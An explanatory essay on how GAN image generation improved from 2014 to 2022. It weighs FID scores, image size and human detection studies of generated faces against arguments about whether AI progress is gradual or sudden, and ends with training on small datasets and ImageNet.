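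The progressive-growing paper includes one comparison on bedrooms that keeps the photographs, image size and scoring code the same. At 128×128 pixels, the sliced Wasserstein distance was 11.25 for Gulrajani and colleagues' April 2017 setup and 4.01 for the new method, with the same limits on network size and training time. The distance fell by more than 60%, as it did on faces, between methods published six months apart.

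That is a steep improvement at a fixed image size, so the 2017 gain did not come only from higher resolution. Without an earlier score on the same measure, the gain can't be expressed as years of progress. Nvidia's researchers also ran the older method themselves, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 have a longer record, with results from several laboratories. The progressive-growing paper lists these Inception Scores for GANs trained without labels, where higher is better:

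- 6.86 for a method that Tim Salimans and colleagues published in June 2016
- 7.86 for Gulrajani and colleagues in April 2017
- 7.90 for Guillermo Grinblat and colleagues in September 2017
- 8.56 on average over ten runs for progressive growing in October 2017, and 8.80 for the best run

The score had been rising by about 0.83 a year. At that rate, the 0.66 gained in October 2017 would have taken about ten months, but it took one. That put the result roughly nine months ahead of the trend, or a year ahead using the best run. Real photographs score 11.24, so the models still had room to improve.

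These numbers are also uncertain. The 2016 paper tested several versions of Salimans's method, and Berthelot and colleagues' table gives it a score of 4.36 rather than 6.86. Starting from 4.36 makes the earlier trend so steep that progressive growing's lead over it shrinks to about two months. Karras and colleagues had also adjusted the gradient penalty specifically for these photographs. Still, on the one record that several groups shared, progressive growing was at most about a year ahead.

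### The chosen faces

Many people formed their impression of smooth progress from Goodfellow's row of five faces, which selection affects in two ways. Each face is one image of the many its generator could make, and the conventions for showing images changed during the period. Goodfellow and colleagues printed random samples in 2014, and Berthelot and colleagues did the same for BEGAN in 2017. The main figure of the progressive-growing paper shows selected faces, with a larger set in an appendix, and StyleGAN used truncation in its image grid to avoid the worst failures. The later faces in the row therefore come from papers that presented their models more favourably, so the row exaggerates the total improvement.

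The choice of papers distorts the row differently, by exaggerating the step of 2017. The row goes straight from CoGAN to progressive growing and leaves out BEGAN. BEGAN was designed to produce convincing faces, while Liu and Tuzel designed CoGAN mainly to produce pairs of matching images. With BEGAN's portraits between the two, the 2017 step looks less dramatic, though still large. A viewer can't tell from the five pictures which of these distortions matters more.

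### A target only since 2014

The reader who objected to Barnett's example was more concerned with the speed of the improvement than its smoothness. He argued that progress is often fast when a measure suddenly becomes a target. Before 2014 hardly anyone was trying to generate faces. Then the number of GAN papers grew from a few a year to thousands, and researchers spent much more on computing. He believed that people could have made far better faces by 2014 if they had cared about the problem earlier. Researchers are already aiming at general intelligence, so he thought the easy gains that sped up progress on faces may not be available there.

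He gave no source for the growth in papers or computing. In Nvidia's face papers, the computing used for the final training run only slightly more than doubled from late 2017 to late 2019, while FID on FFHQ fell by about 65%. More computing helped, but most of that improvement came from better designs and training methods.

The effect of the thousands of papers is harder to judge. After October 2017 a single group at Nvidia set every record in the face series, but its loss functions, its gradient penalties and the normalisation behind StyleGAN's styles all came from other people's work. A larger field gave Nvidia's researchers more ideas to try, which supports the objection.

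Barnett had offered GANs only as an example, not as evidence about takeoff, but in his reply he also said it was hard to deny that they fitted his definition, since the papers got "gradually and predictably better". He conceded that there might have been a discontinuity in 2014, when faces first became a target. The objector answered that he had doubted only the example's value as evidence for a relatively quick takeoff.

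They ended up close to agreement, but Barnett's reply looks too confident given the measurements. "Gradually" fits the FID scores of 2017–2019 but not the width of the images, which grew eightfold in one step. "Predictably" is even more doubtful, because someone extrapolating image size from 2014–2016 would have expected megapixel faces three years later than they came.

### Finding the curve afterwards

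Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to advance abruptly, has a broader objection to arguments from smooth curves. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot, without having looked gradual at the time on the measures they cared about. The post gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The result is a paper in a minor journal in the year it rises from 5 to 15, and a complete change in society in the year it rises from 66 to 200. The rate of improvement was the same in both years, but nobody had the right measure at the time.

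The curve that now makes GAN progress look smooth uses FID, which was introduced in 2017, so nobody could have drawn it during the first three years. Sliced Wasserstein distance was first used to test GANs in the same paper whose improvement it showed. An older measure, multi-scale structural similarity, barely changed on faces, going from 0.2854 for Gulrajani and colleagues' setup to 0.2828 for the finished 2017 model, although the pictures had clearly improved. Karras and colleagues explained that it compares generated images only with each other, not with photographs.

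A steady fall in FID doesn't mean that people noticed a steady change. If viewers begin to mistake generated portraits for photographs once the faults drop below some level, an ordinary year's improvement can be enough to bring them below it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects mostly continuous progress, replies that the smoothness of progress depends on what people are trying to improve. Features that nobody is optimising can change suddenly because easy gains remain, whereas a measure that many people are working on tends to move in small steps. *Astral Codex Ten* compares the first case to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies will be trying hard to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve smoothly. He still put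 the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The jump in image size looks like progress on a neglected feature. The public datasets stopped far short of a megapixel, so few people could have been optimising for images of that size. Marchesi, who was, needed only an enlarged version of a 2015 design. Two groups took up image size within months of each other, while quality at a fixed size, which everybody was working on, improved in smaller steps. But this is an interpretation after the fact, and Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that nobody had identified image size as the neglected feature beforehand.

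### Video

Barnett expected GAN video to improve gradually and not to reach high definition as early as late 2019. Still images were a poor basis for that confidence, since they had gone from 128 to 1024 pixels in sixteen months.

In one sense the prediction had already failed. The progressive-growing paper of 2017 came with a video of faces morphing into one another. Karras and colleagues drew a random latent code for every frame, at 60 frames a second, and smoothed the codes over time so that the faces changed gradually. Their network could produce faces at 1024×1024.

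But the network was trained only on still photographs, so it had not learned how a head moves or what happens next in a scene. If video means generated events, the animation doesn't count. These generators were also weakest at motion. Nvidia's researchers took until 2021 to fix first the teeth and then the hair, which stuck in place as the face moved. Portraits in motion did improve in stages over several years, as Barnett had expected, even though the individual frames had been large since 2017.

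## When did people stop telling generated faces from photographs?

Since 2015, researchers have tested whether people can tell generated images from real ones by showing them a mixture of both and counting their mistakes. FID and image size describe sets of pictures, so they don't measure this directly. In the only test that showed the same viewers faces from three successive Nvidia models, people usually recognized the 2017 model's faces as generated, did no better than chance on StyleGAN's, and mistook most of StyleGAN2's for photographs. But results depend heavily on who was looking, for how long and at which pictures, so the date when people could no longer tell the difference varies between tests.

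### From 15 volunteers to a standard test

The LAPGAN paper included an early test of this kind, though not with faces. Denton and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to judge whether tiny pictures of objects and animals were real. Some were photographs, and the rest came from the original GAN or one of two versions of LAPGAN. Each picture appeared for between 50 milliseconds and two seconds before a grey image replaced it. Over about 10,000 judgments, the volunteers accepted as real around 40% of the pictures from the better version of LAPGAN, whose networks also received the name of the object. They accepted at most 10% of the original GAN's pictures and more than 90% of the photographs. LAPGAN was a large improvement, but people could still tell its pictures from photographs, even at a size that hides most faults.

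Four years later, in *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to replace such one-off experiments with a standard test, starting with faces. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and admitted only those who correctly sorted at least 65% of the real and 65% of the generated images in a trial set. Each worker then judged 50 photographs and 50 generated images with no time limit, knowing that half were fake and earning two cents for each correct answer. Thirty new workers judged each model's images, which were drawn at random from 5,000 it had generated. The photographs came from the model's training set.

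The workers judged celebrity faces shrunk to 64×64 pixels. They misjudged 3.8% of the images when the fakes came from Gulrajani and colleagues' method, 10.0% when they came from BEGAN, 40.3% when they came from progressive growing, and 50.7% when they came from StyleGAN.

StyleGAN did much worse at full size. In the spring of 2019, these screened and paid workers misclassified 27.6% of images on 1024×1024 faces from FFHQ. The generated faces were made with truncation, which pulls each face towards the average one. Without truncation the error rate fell to 19.0%.

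Zhou and colleagues also ran a timed version of the test. Each face appeared for half a second at first, then for less time after correct answers and more time after mistakes. Workers needed about 439 milliseconds to reliably tell StyleGAN's small faces from photographs, and 364 for those made by progressive growing. They could do the same for the two older models' faces at 100 milliseconds, the shortest time the test allowed.

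### Reading a score of 50%

A 50% error rate doesn't prove that viewers saw no difference between generated faces and photographs, even though random guessing would give the same rate. Someone who called every picture real would also be wrong exactly half the time. StyleGAN's 50.7% on small faces is the average of two quite different rates, since workers took 62.2% of the generated faces for photographs and 39.3% of the photographs for fakes.

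Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from a leaning towards one answer by calculating a sensitivity index:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of photographs that viewers judge real, and $F$ is the same share for generated faces. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A viewer who judges 84% of the photographs and 16% of the fakes real has a $d'$ of about 2, while one who judges 84% of both real has a $d'$ of 0. For StyleGAN's small faces, $d'$ is $z(0.607) - z(0.622)$, or 0.27 − 0.31, which is almost zero.

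The index can also be negative, which means viewers accept generated faces as real more often than they accept photographs. Unlike viewers who are guessing, they are responding to some real difference between the two sets and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

Chance-level accuracy is also an average over faces and viewers. A set can average 50% because every face is ambiguous, or because half are obvious and nearly everyone misjudges the other half. Some viewers are much better than others. The ANU Reporter's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* quotes a researcher, Dr Dunn, who suspects there are "super-AI-face-detectors" whose strategies might be teachable.

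### Three generators, one set of viewers

*More Real than Real* (Lago, Pasquini and colleagues, 2021) is the most useful comparison of successive generators. Between July and November 2020, the researchers collected answers from 630 volunteers, mostly young Europeans recruited through personal and professional contacts, and kept 600 after removing inattentive ones. Each volunteer saw 15 real faces from a pool of 150 FFHQ photographs, five faces from a pool of 50 for each of progressive growing, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, and four easy control images. Each face appeared for three seconds, 10 centimetres wide, and volunteers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was synthetic. Nobody told them that half the images were real.

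Participants correctly identified progressive growing's faces as synthetic about 80% of the time. They responded to StyleGAN's faces much as they did to photographs, and they correctly identified StyleGAN2's faces only 26% of the time. They judged 68% of StyleGAN2's faces real, compared with 52% of the photographs. The more often a StyleGAN2 face deceived participants, the more confident they were in their judgments of it.

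This is close to a like-for-like test, because the viewers, viewing time and photographs were the same for all three models. The training data may have differed, though. The original progressive growing model learned from celebrity portraits, while the photographs here came from FFHQ. If Lago and colleagues used that published model, viewers may have spotted its faces partly because of the kind of portrait it had learned.

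### Other tests of StyleGAN2

Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces*, showed people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked which was which. They took 1,500 StyleGAN2 faces from the public website thispersondoesnotexist.com and made another 1,000 by stitching together triangles cut from photographs of similar-looking people. In their first experiment, 176 Mechanical Turk workers judged 1,000 pairs, half with StyleGAN2 faces and half with stitched ones. About 11 workers judged each pair, with no time limit.

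The workers did no better than chance. Their average score was slightly below 50% (test statistic −1.83), and guessing would produce a score that low only about three times in a hundred. But the average combines the stitched faces with StyleGAN2's, so it is weaker evidence about StyleGAN2 alone than Lago and colleagues' result.

The best-known test came the next year, in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022). The study matched 400 StyleGAN2 faces with 400 photographs of people of similar age, race, gender and general appearance. In the first of three experiments, 315 paid participants each judged 128 of these faces one at a time and were right 48.2% of the time. Over about 40,000 judgments, random guessing would almost never miss 50% by 1.8 points. The judgments are not independent, because the same people and faces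 recur, which weakens that comparison, but the small shortfall may well be real.

In the second experiment, 219 new participants first learned about common faults in generated faces and then got feedback after every answer. Training raised accuracy by about 11 points, but only to 59.0%.

In the third experiment, 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness rather than realism, on a scale from 1 to 7. The generated faces scored 7.7% higher on average, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. If the photographs averaged about 4, the gap was roughly a third of a point. Smiling can't explain the gap, because 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the generated ones. Nightingale and Farid suggested that generated faces lie closer to the average face, which people tend to trust more.

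### How the choice of pictures affects the result

The choice of images can make a test much easier or harder. Truncation is an automatic way of choosing them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it raised people's error rate on StyleGAN faces by nearly nine points, although it worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Across the six face models they tested, they found almost no correlation between FID and human error.

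Backgrounds matter because generators have trouble with them. A fifth of the volunteers in the study by Lago and colleagues explained how they had decided. Among those who were right at least 70% of the time, 67% mentioned the background and 47% the hair. Among those who did no better than guessing, the figures were 14% and 13%, and most had concentrated on the face itself. A test that uses only plain backgrounds or crops tightly around the face removes the best clues, so it would show that the face is convincing but not that the whole picture is. Shen and colleagues cropped every image around the detected face and shrank it to 300×400 pixels, and the shrinking would also hide fine faults.

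The source of the real photographs matters too. Zhou and colleagues, Lago and colleagues, and Nightingale and Farid all used photographs of the kind the generator had trained on. These share the generated faces' cropping, sharpness and lighting, so viewers can't succeed by noticing that the two collections look different. The test is therefore a fair check on whether the generator has matched its training photographs, though a generator that copied them would also pass, as it would with FID.

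The result also depends on the quality of these photographs. Zhou and colleagues note that a score above 50% is relative to the training set, and some sets already look less than fully real because their pictures are small. FFHQ contains ordinary Flickr portraits, and viewers in Lago and colleagues' test almost never judged some of them to be real. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by using portraits from a separate research collection, and their results were much the same. If the collections don't match, viewers can see a difference between the real and generated faces, but that difference doesn't show which faces are real.

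### AI hyperrealism

Elizabeth Miller of the Australian National University and her colleagues call the tendency to judge generated faces human more often than real ones "AI hyperrealism". They set out to explain it in *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, *Psychological Science*). According to Freethink's *A new study reveals we can no longer tell AI-generated faces*, 610 people saw 100 faces one at a time and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated faces on 14 attributes, such as attractiveness and whether the eyes seemed alive. The three faces that participants found most human were all generated.

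The effect concerned white faces. The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* (2023) reports that people perceived white generated faces as more human than photographs of real people. Unequal training data is a plausible reason, since a generator should learn best the faces that appear most often in its training data. Lago and colleagues found a large effect using only white faces, which they chose because most datasets lean towards them. Nightingale and Farid also included Black, East Asian and South Asian faces, and accuracy in their study was barely below chance. The two studies differ in other ways, but their results fit Miller's.

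Generated faces can look more human than real ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* summarises Miller and colleagues' explanation that people find generated faces more average, more familiar and less memorable, and mistake those qualities for signs of a real person. Real faces are more often odd in some way, and truncation would widen the difference.

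Ivory and Nightingale (2026) calculated how average each face was from its geometry and found no meaningful relationship with how often people classified it correctly, whether the face was real or came from a GAN or a diffusion model. This casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that typical proportions alone make a face look real. It doesn't rule out Miller and colleagues' version, which relies on how average a face seems to people.

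Hyperrealism also occurs with StyleGAN3. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) describes a test of 664 people, including "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Before training, ordinary participants spotted 31% of the generated faces and super-recognisers 41%. Lago and colleagues' 26% for StyleGAN2 came from different viewers, so we can't conclude from the five-point gap that StyleGAN3's faces were easier to spot, though there is no sign that they were harder.

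### Are diffusion faces harder to spot?

In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, Farid wrote that faces from text-to-image diffusion models seemed to him slightly less photorealistic than those from GANs, though he had not run a formal study. He expected the diffusion faces to improve.

He then helped to test it, in a study led by Alexis McGuire, a doctoral student at Lancaster. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that 169 participants judged 96 faces and were right 58.4% of the time. They found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. This comparison is the most reliable one here because the same people judged both kinds of face in one session. The overall 58.4% averages over photographs and both kinds of fake, so the ten-point difference from Nightingale and Farid's 48.2%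 can't be attributed to diffusion.

A new group rated the trustworthiness of the faces from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 4.03, the GAN faces 4.36 and the diffusion faces 4.70. The diffusion faces were trusted most even though they were the less realistic of the two generated sets, so trust ratings can't replace a test of photorealism.

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults 20 photographs from FFHQ and 20 faces from McGuire's study that Adobe's Firefly diffusion model had generated. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds, after a short practice with labelled examples. Accuracy was 65.5% and the average $d'$ was 0.85. Participants judged about 74% of the photographs and 43% of the Firefly faces to be real, so there was no hyperrealism. Those who said they had relied more on skin smoothness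 did better.

That result is weaker evidence against diffusion models than it looks. StyleGAN2 was trained to imitate the FFHQ collection, while Firefly is a general image generator, so there is no particular reason its faces should match FFHQ. The smooth skin may be a matter of photographic style, which another prompt could perhaps change. The Firefly faces were also not new in 2026, so the study can't show how that year's generators would do.

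Other recent tests give a wide range of scores. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people classify images in an online game and found an average accuracy of 54%. He deliberately chose 120 difficult cases, with the fakes made in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), viewers identified 76% of the generated images correctly, but accuracy on single images ranged from 32% to 99%. Viewers recognized one portrait as generated 92% of the time and one full-body picture 99% of the time. Because accuracy varies so much between images, the average depends heavily on which images a test includes.

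*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that viewers could not tell generated images from photographs even when they already knew the face. That should be a harder test, because people can compare the picture with memory. So newer systems can produce convincing faces, but in the only test that showed both diffusion and GAN faces to the same people, viewers found the diffusion faces less realistic.

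### Gradual or sudden?

As viewers' sensitivity ($d'$) falls in equal steps, their error rate rises by increasing amounts. A viewer with no bias towards either answer misjudges about 7% of images at a $d'$ of 3, 16% at 2, 31% at 1 and 50% at 0. Measured by error rate, steady progress would therefore look slow at first and then seem to speed up as the fakes became convincing. Sensitivity is the better measure of whether progress was smooth, and two studies make it possible to track it across generators.

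| Generator | Date | $d'$, faces at 64×64 (from Zhou and colleagues' error rates) | $d'$, faces shown for 3 seconds (Lago and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGAN | March 2017 | 2.6 | – |
| Gulrajani and colleagues' method | April 2017 | 3.7 | – |
| Progressive growing | October 2017 | 0.5 | 1.32 |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| StyleGAN2 | December 2019 | – | −0.68 |

Only scores in the same column are directly comparable. StyleGAN's $d'$ is about 1.2 for full-size faces under Zhou and colleagues' rules but 0.02 under Lago and colleagues' rules, even though the generator is the same and both sets of photographs came from FFHQ. Screening, payment and unlimited time made nearly as much difference as the advance from progressive growing to StyleGAN.

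For small faces, sensitivity fell abruptly, from 2.6 to 0.5 in the seven months between BEGAN and progressive growing, then by about another 0.5 in the next fourteen months. All the faces were the same size, so the jump to megapixel images can't be the cause. The two older models may have trained badly, since Zhou and colleagues used the published settings on a new set of pictures, and StyleGAN had the benefit of truncation while progressive growing did not. Even so, the first drop is too large to dismiss, and it matches the steep gain at fixed size that Karras and colleagues measured on faces and bedrooms in 2017.

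From then on the decline was gradual. Lago and colleagues' figures fall by 1.3 in the fourteen months to StyleGAN and by 0.7 in the year to StyleGAN2, and show no sudden break where viewers reached chance. Yet the share of generated faces that people recognized as generated fell from about 80% to 26% in just over two years. Someone who had looked at generated faces in 2017 and again at the start of 2020 would reasonably have thought the change was sudden.

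## Did the gains extend beyond faces?

Most tests on human viewers used portraits, which are an unusually easy subject. FID scores show that the gains extended to photographs of cars, cats, churches and horses, as long as each network learned only one subject. Until 2022, Nvidia's generators did badly on collections that mix hundreds of subjects. Researchers disagree about whether GANs had reached a limit on such collections or nobody had tried hard enough.

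### One network per subject

In 2017 Karras and colleagues used progressive growing to train a separate network for each of the 30 LSUN categories at 256×256 pixels, with the same settings throughout. Each network got 100,000 photographs and their mirror images, except those for bedrooms and dogs, which got all the photographs LSUN had. The researchers thought the overall quality was high, although some categories worked better than others. The experiment shows that the method worked beyond faces. It doesn't show how much the method improved on earlier ones, because the researchers knew of no earlier results for most of the categories.

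Karras and colleagues scored the next two models, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, on four LSUN categories, which allows a quantitative comparison. The car network trained on 893,000 photographs. The other LSUN dataset sizes below come from the 2023 survey *AI-Generated Content (AIGC) for Various Data Modalities*.

| Subject | Photographs | Image size | StyleGAN FID | StyleGAN2 FID | Fall in FID | Path length |
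|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 70,000 | 1024×1024 | 4.40 | 2.84 | 35% | 212 → 145 |
| Cars | 893,000 | 512×384 | 3.27 | 2.32 | 29% | 1,485 → 416 |
| Cats | 1.6 million | 256×256 | 8.53 | 6.93 | 19% | 924 → 439 |
| Horses | 2.0 million | 256×256 | 3.83 | 3.43 | 10% | 1,405 → 338 |
| Churches | 126,000 | 256×256 | 4.21 | 3.86 | 8% | 742 → 342 |

FID improved on every subject, but most on faces, and it probably understates the progress on the others. Perceptual path length fell by more than half on all four LSUN subjects, and it had separated well-formed cats from broken ones when FID could not. Two car generators also had the same FID of 3.27, but the one with the shorter path length produced car-shaped objects more often.

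StyleGAN2's design also suited faces best. Of the nine combinations of generator and discriminator the researchers tried, the one they adopted had the lowest FID on faces. On cars it scored 3.19, worse than the 2.66 scored by a combination with residual connections in both networks.

### Why cats lagged

Cats were harder to generate than faces, and a shortage of photographs can't explain why. LSUN has about 23 times as many cats as FFHQ has faces, and the cat images were much smaller, so the model had fewer pixels to generate. Karras and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the variation in poses, zoom levels and backgrounds. A cat can be curled up, stretched out or half hidden behind a chair, and it can fill the frame or occupy one corner.

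Changing StyleGAN's noise inputs rearranged single hairs and pores on faces, but on cats it also moved the paws. The network seems to have treated a limb's position partly as random detail, although that position should follow from the animal's pose.

### What makes a portrait easy

Portraits avoid most of these problems because the researchers had removed the variation before training began. For CelebA-HQ, they took the positions of the eyes, $e_0$ and $e_1$, and of the corners of the mouth, $m_0$ and $m_1$, and calculated

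$$x' = e_1 - e_0, \qquad y' = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_0+e_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_0+m_1)$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_0+e_1) - 0.1\,y', \qquad s = \max(4.0\,|x'|,\; 3.6\,|y'|)$$

The first line gives the distance and direction from one eye to the other and from the mouth up to the eyes. The second gives the centre $c$ and the side $s$ of the square crop.

Suppose the eyes are 400 and 600 pixels from the left edge and 500 from the top, and the middle of the mouth is 200 pixels below the point between them. Then the side of the square, $s$, is 800 pixels, and its centre is 500 pixels across and 520 down. After resizing to 1024×1024, the eyes are 384 and 640 pixels from the left and 486 from the top. If the photographer had stood closer, so that every distance in the picture doubled, the eyes would end up in the same places. A generator trained on such pictures does not have to learn where to place the subject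 or how large to make it.

Nvidia's 2021 StyleGAN3 paper reported that StyleGAN2 did better when the faces were aligned, with an FID of about 2.7 on the aligned FFHQ faces and about 3.8 on an unaligned version of them.

The subject also makes the task easier. A portrait shows one upright head from the front or slightly to one side, and every head has the same parts in the same order. The generator therefore has to match a distribution with few separate modes, or clusters of similar images.

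Separate modes are a problem because a generator changes its image gradually as the latent code changes. A code halfway between those of two portraits usually produces another plausible face, but some codes between a ship and a horse have to produce images that resemble nothing real. Karras and colleagues called these images "ghosts" in 2017. They thought ghosts were the main reason for the gap between the best earlier GAN Inception Scores on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object: 7.90 without labels and 8.87 with them. A label tells the network which class to draw, so it can avoid many of the transitions between classes.

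Results for cats show how much the framing matters. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on 5,153 close-ups of cats' faces at 512×512 pixels and got an FID of 5.13. That is better than the 6.93 for LSUN's cats, with about 1/300 as many photographs and at a higher resolution. The comparison is rough because the photographs differ and a network can copy a small collection more easily than a large one. But small collections also tend to raise FID, so the close-ups had no clear advantage in the scoring.

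The same paper also reports results for networks trained on one subject and then on another. A network trained first on LSUN's dogs learned faces as well as one trained first on other faces. Only the dog network was a useful start for learning cats, while the others had been trained on less varied collections, such as faces.

### Good results from a few thousand photographs

Most subjects have no image collection like FFHQ. Karras and colleagues estimated that a modern high-resolution GAN needed between 100,000 and a million images, which was far too many for fields such as medicine. With fewer images, the discriminator starts to recognise individual training photographs and its feedback to the generator becomes meaningless.

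"Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data" reports the results of training StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ of different sizes. Every run started in the same way, but FID eventually stopped falling and began to rise, and it did so earlier with fewer photographs. The discriminator's scores for real and generated faces drifted apart, and it began to score real photographs it had not trained on more like generated ones.

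The usual way to prevent overfitting in image recognition is to add altered copies of the training images, for example rotated or noisy ones. A GAN trained on such copies learns to produce rotated and noisy images too. Adaptive discriminator augmentation avoids this by altering what the discriminator sees:

1. Apply a series of random changes, such as flips, rotations, shifts and colour adjustments, to every image before it reaches the discriminator, whether real or generated. Each change happens with probability $p$.
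2. When training the generator, pass its images through the same random changes and work backwards through them to adjust its weights.
3. Every four batches, estimate how much the discriminator is overfitting. Raise $p$ a little if it is overfitting too much and lower it if too little.

The discriminator hardly ever sees an unaltered face, so it is surprising that the generator learns to make them. Karras and colleagues explain it as follows. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the distribution of real images, $\mathbf{x}$ the distribution of generated ones, and $\mathcal{T}$ the effect of the random changes on a whole distribution. The discriminator can only push the generator towards

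$$\mathcal{T}\mathbf{x} = \mathcal{T}\mathbf{y}$$

If $\mathcal{T}$ is invertible, meaning that the original distribution can be worked out from the altered one, the only solution is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{y}$. Individual images don't have to be recoverable. For example, replacing 90% of images with black squares is invertible, because one can ignore the black squares and study the rest.

Rotation shows how this can fail. Suppose the change is a random turn of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. If it is always applied, a quarter of the faces end up in each position, whichever way they faced at first, so the discriminator can't detect that a generator is making sideways faces. If it is applied with probability $p = 0.8$, 40% of the photographs stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other positions. A generator of sideways faces would produce a different pattern, which the discriminator can detect.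 The researchers found in experiments that changes were unlikely to leak into the generated images as long as $p$ stayed below 0.8.

To set $p$ automatically, they used the average sign of the discriminator's raw score on the training photographs:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

The measure is 0 when the discriminator gives positive scores to half of the photographs and 1 when it gives positive scores to all of them. The researchers aimed for 0.6, which corresponds to 80% positive scores.

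The scores below are for networks trained from scratch on small collections. MetFaces contains faces from the Metropolitan Museum of Art's collection, and BreCaHAD contains microscope images of breast tissue.

| Collection | Images | FID, StyleGAN2 | FID with adaptive augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| BreCaHAD | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Cat close-ups | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 |
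| Dog close-ups | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| Close-ups of wild animals | 4,738 | 3.48 | 3.05 |

FID is unreliable on the smallest datasets, so the researchers also calculated the kernel inception distance, which doesn't have the same bias. It fell by about 93% on MetFaces and 97% on BreCaHAD, so FID's bias doesn't explain the gains. The researchers chose the printed samples at random and reported that nearly all looked convincing with slight truncation.

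The dog and cat close-ups have similar framing and similar numbers of photographs, but the dogs' FID remained about twice as high. This may be because head shape varies more among dog breeds than among cats, though the paper doesn't test this.

Augmentation reduced the number of photographs a GAN needed, though every type of augmentation made the results worse with the full FFHQ set and its mirror images. In tests on subsets of FFHQ, quality was generally poor below 30,000 photographs without augmentation and still reasonable at 5,000 with it. GANs could therefore be trained on many more subjects, but each subject still needed its own network or its own round of training.

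With labels, adaptive augmentation gave an FID of 3.49 on CIFAR-10, compared with the previous record of 5.59. Further tuning lowered it to 2.42. Much of that improvement came from switching off style mixing during training, path length regularisation and the discriminator's residual connections, all of which had been highly beneficial on faces. Karras and colleagues found this "somewhat alarming" and took it as a sign that conclusions from CIFAR-10 may not hold elsewhere. Design choices that worked on faces may also have been a handicap on mixed subjects.

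### ImageNet

The standard test for mixed subjects was ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (EBGAN, 2016) moved from bedrooms and aligned faces to ImageNet, which it called "an extensively larger and wilder space".

BigGAN, which Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan published in September 2018, was the first GAN to do well on ImageNet. It generated good dogs, but also lettuce that turned into melted cheese. It is class-conditional, so the user chooses one of the 1,000 categories. At 128×128 pixels, BigGAN reduced the best FID from 18.6 to 7.4 and raised the best Inception Score from 52.5 to 166.5. That 60% fall in FID is larger than either of Nvidia's later steps on FFHQ. In *StyleGAN-XL* (2022), Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger attribute BigGAN's success mainly to larger batches and networks.

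BigGAN trained less reliably than StyleGAN2. When Karras and colleagues trained a version of BigGAN without labels on FFHQ, about half of the runs failed, while repeated runs of StyleGAN2 gave nearly identical scores.

Nvidia's designs had the opposite weakness. StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 gave poor results when trained on ImageNet, and some researchers suspected that an architecture built for fine control was too restrictive for varied images. Sauer and colleagues found that StyleGAN3 did badly too, but they blamed the training method. They changed it in stages and trained each version for 15 GPU-days at 128×128 pixels.

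| Version (each row adds to the last) | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 53.57 | 15.30 |
| Pretrained features for the discriminator, shorter latent code | 22.98 | 57.62 |
| Pretrained descriptions of each category | 20.91 | 35.79 |
| Progressive growing | 19.51 | 35.74 |
| Second pretrained network | 12.43 | 56.72 |
| Guidance from a classifier (StyleGAN-XL) | 12.24 | 86.21 |

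The changes in the second row accounted for about three-quarters of the total fall in FID. The discriminators took as input the features that an already trained image-recognition network extracted from each picture, rather than the pixels, so they did not have to learn from scratch what distinguishes one object from another. The latent code shrank from 512 numbers to 64 because an earlier estimate suggested that ImageNet photographs vary in only about 40 independent ways.

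This version produced nearly the same image every time within each category, with a recall of only 0.004. The next change gave the networks a description of each category based on the average features of its photographs, which raised recall to 0.15. Progressive growing, which StyleGAN2 had abandoned, also returned, with a schedule designed to keep details from getting stuck in place.

StyleGAN-XL was three times as large as StyleGAN3 and was the first model to generate images of ImageNet categories at 1024×1024 pixels. Sauer and colleagues reported that it scored better than existing GANs and diffusion models, and that at 512×512 it matched the earlier diffusion record after 400 GPU-days of training, compared with 1,914 for the diffusion model.

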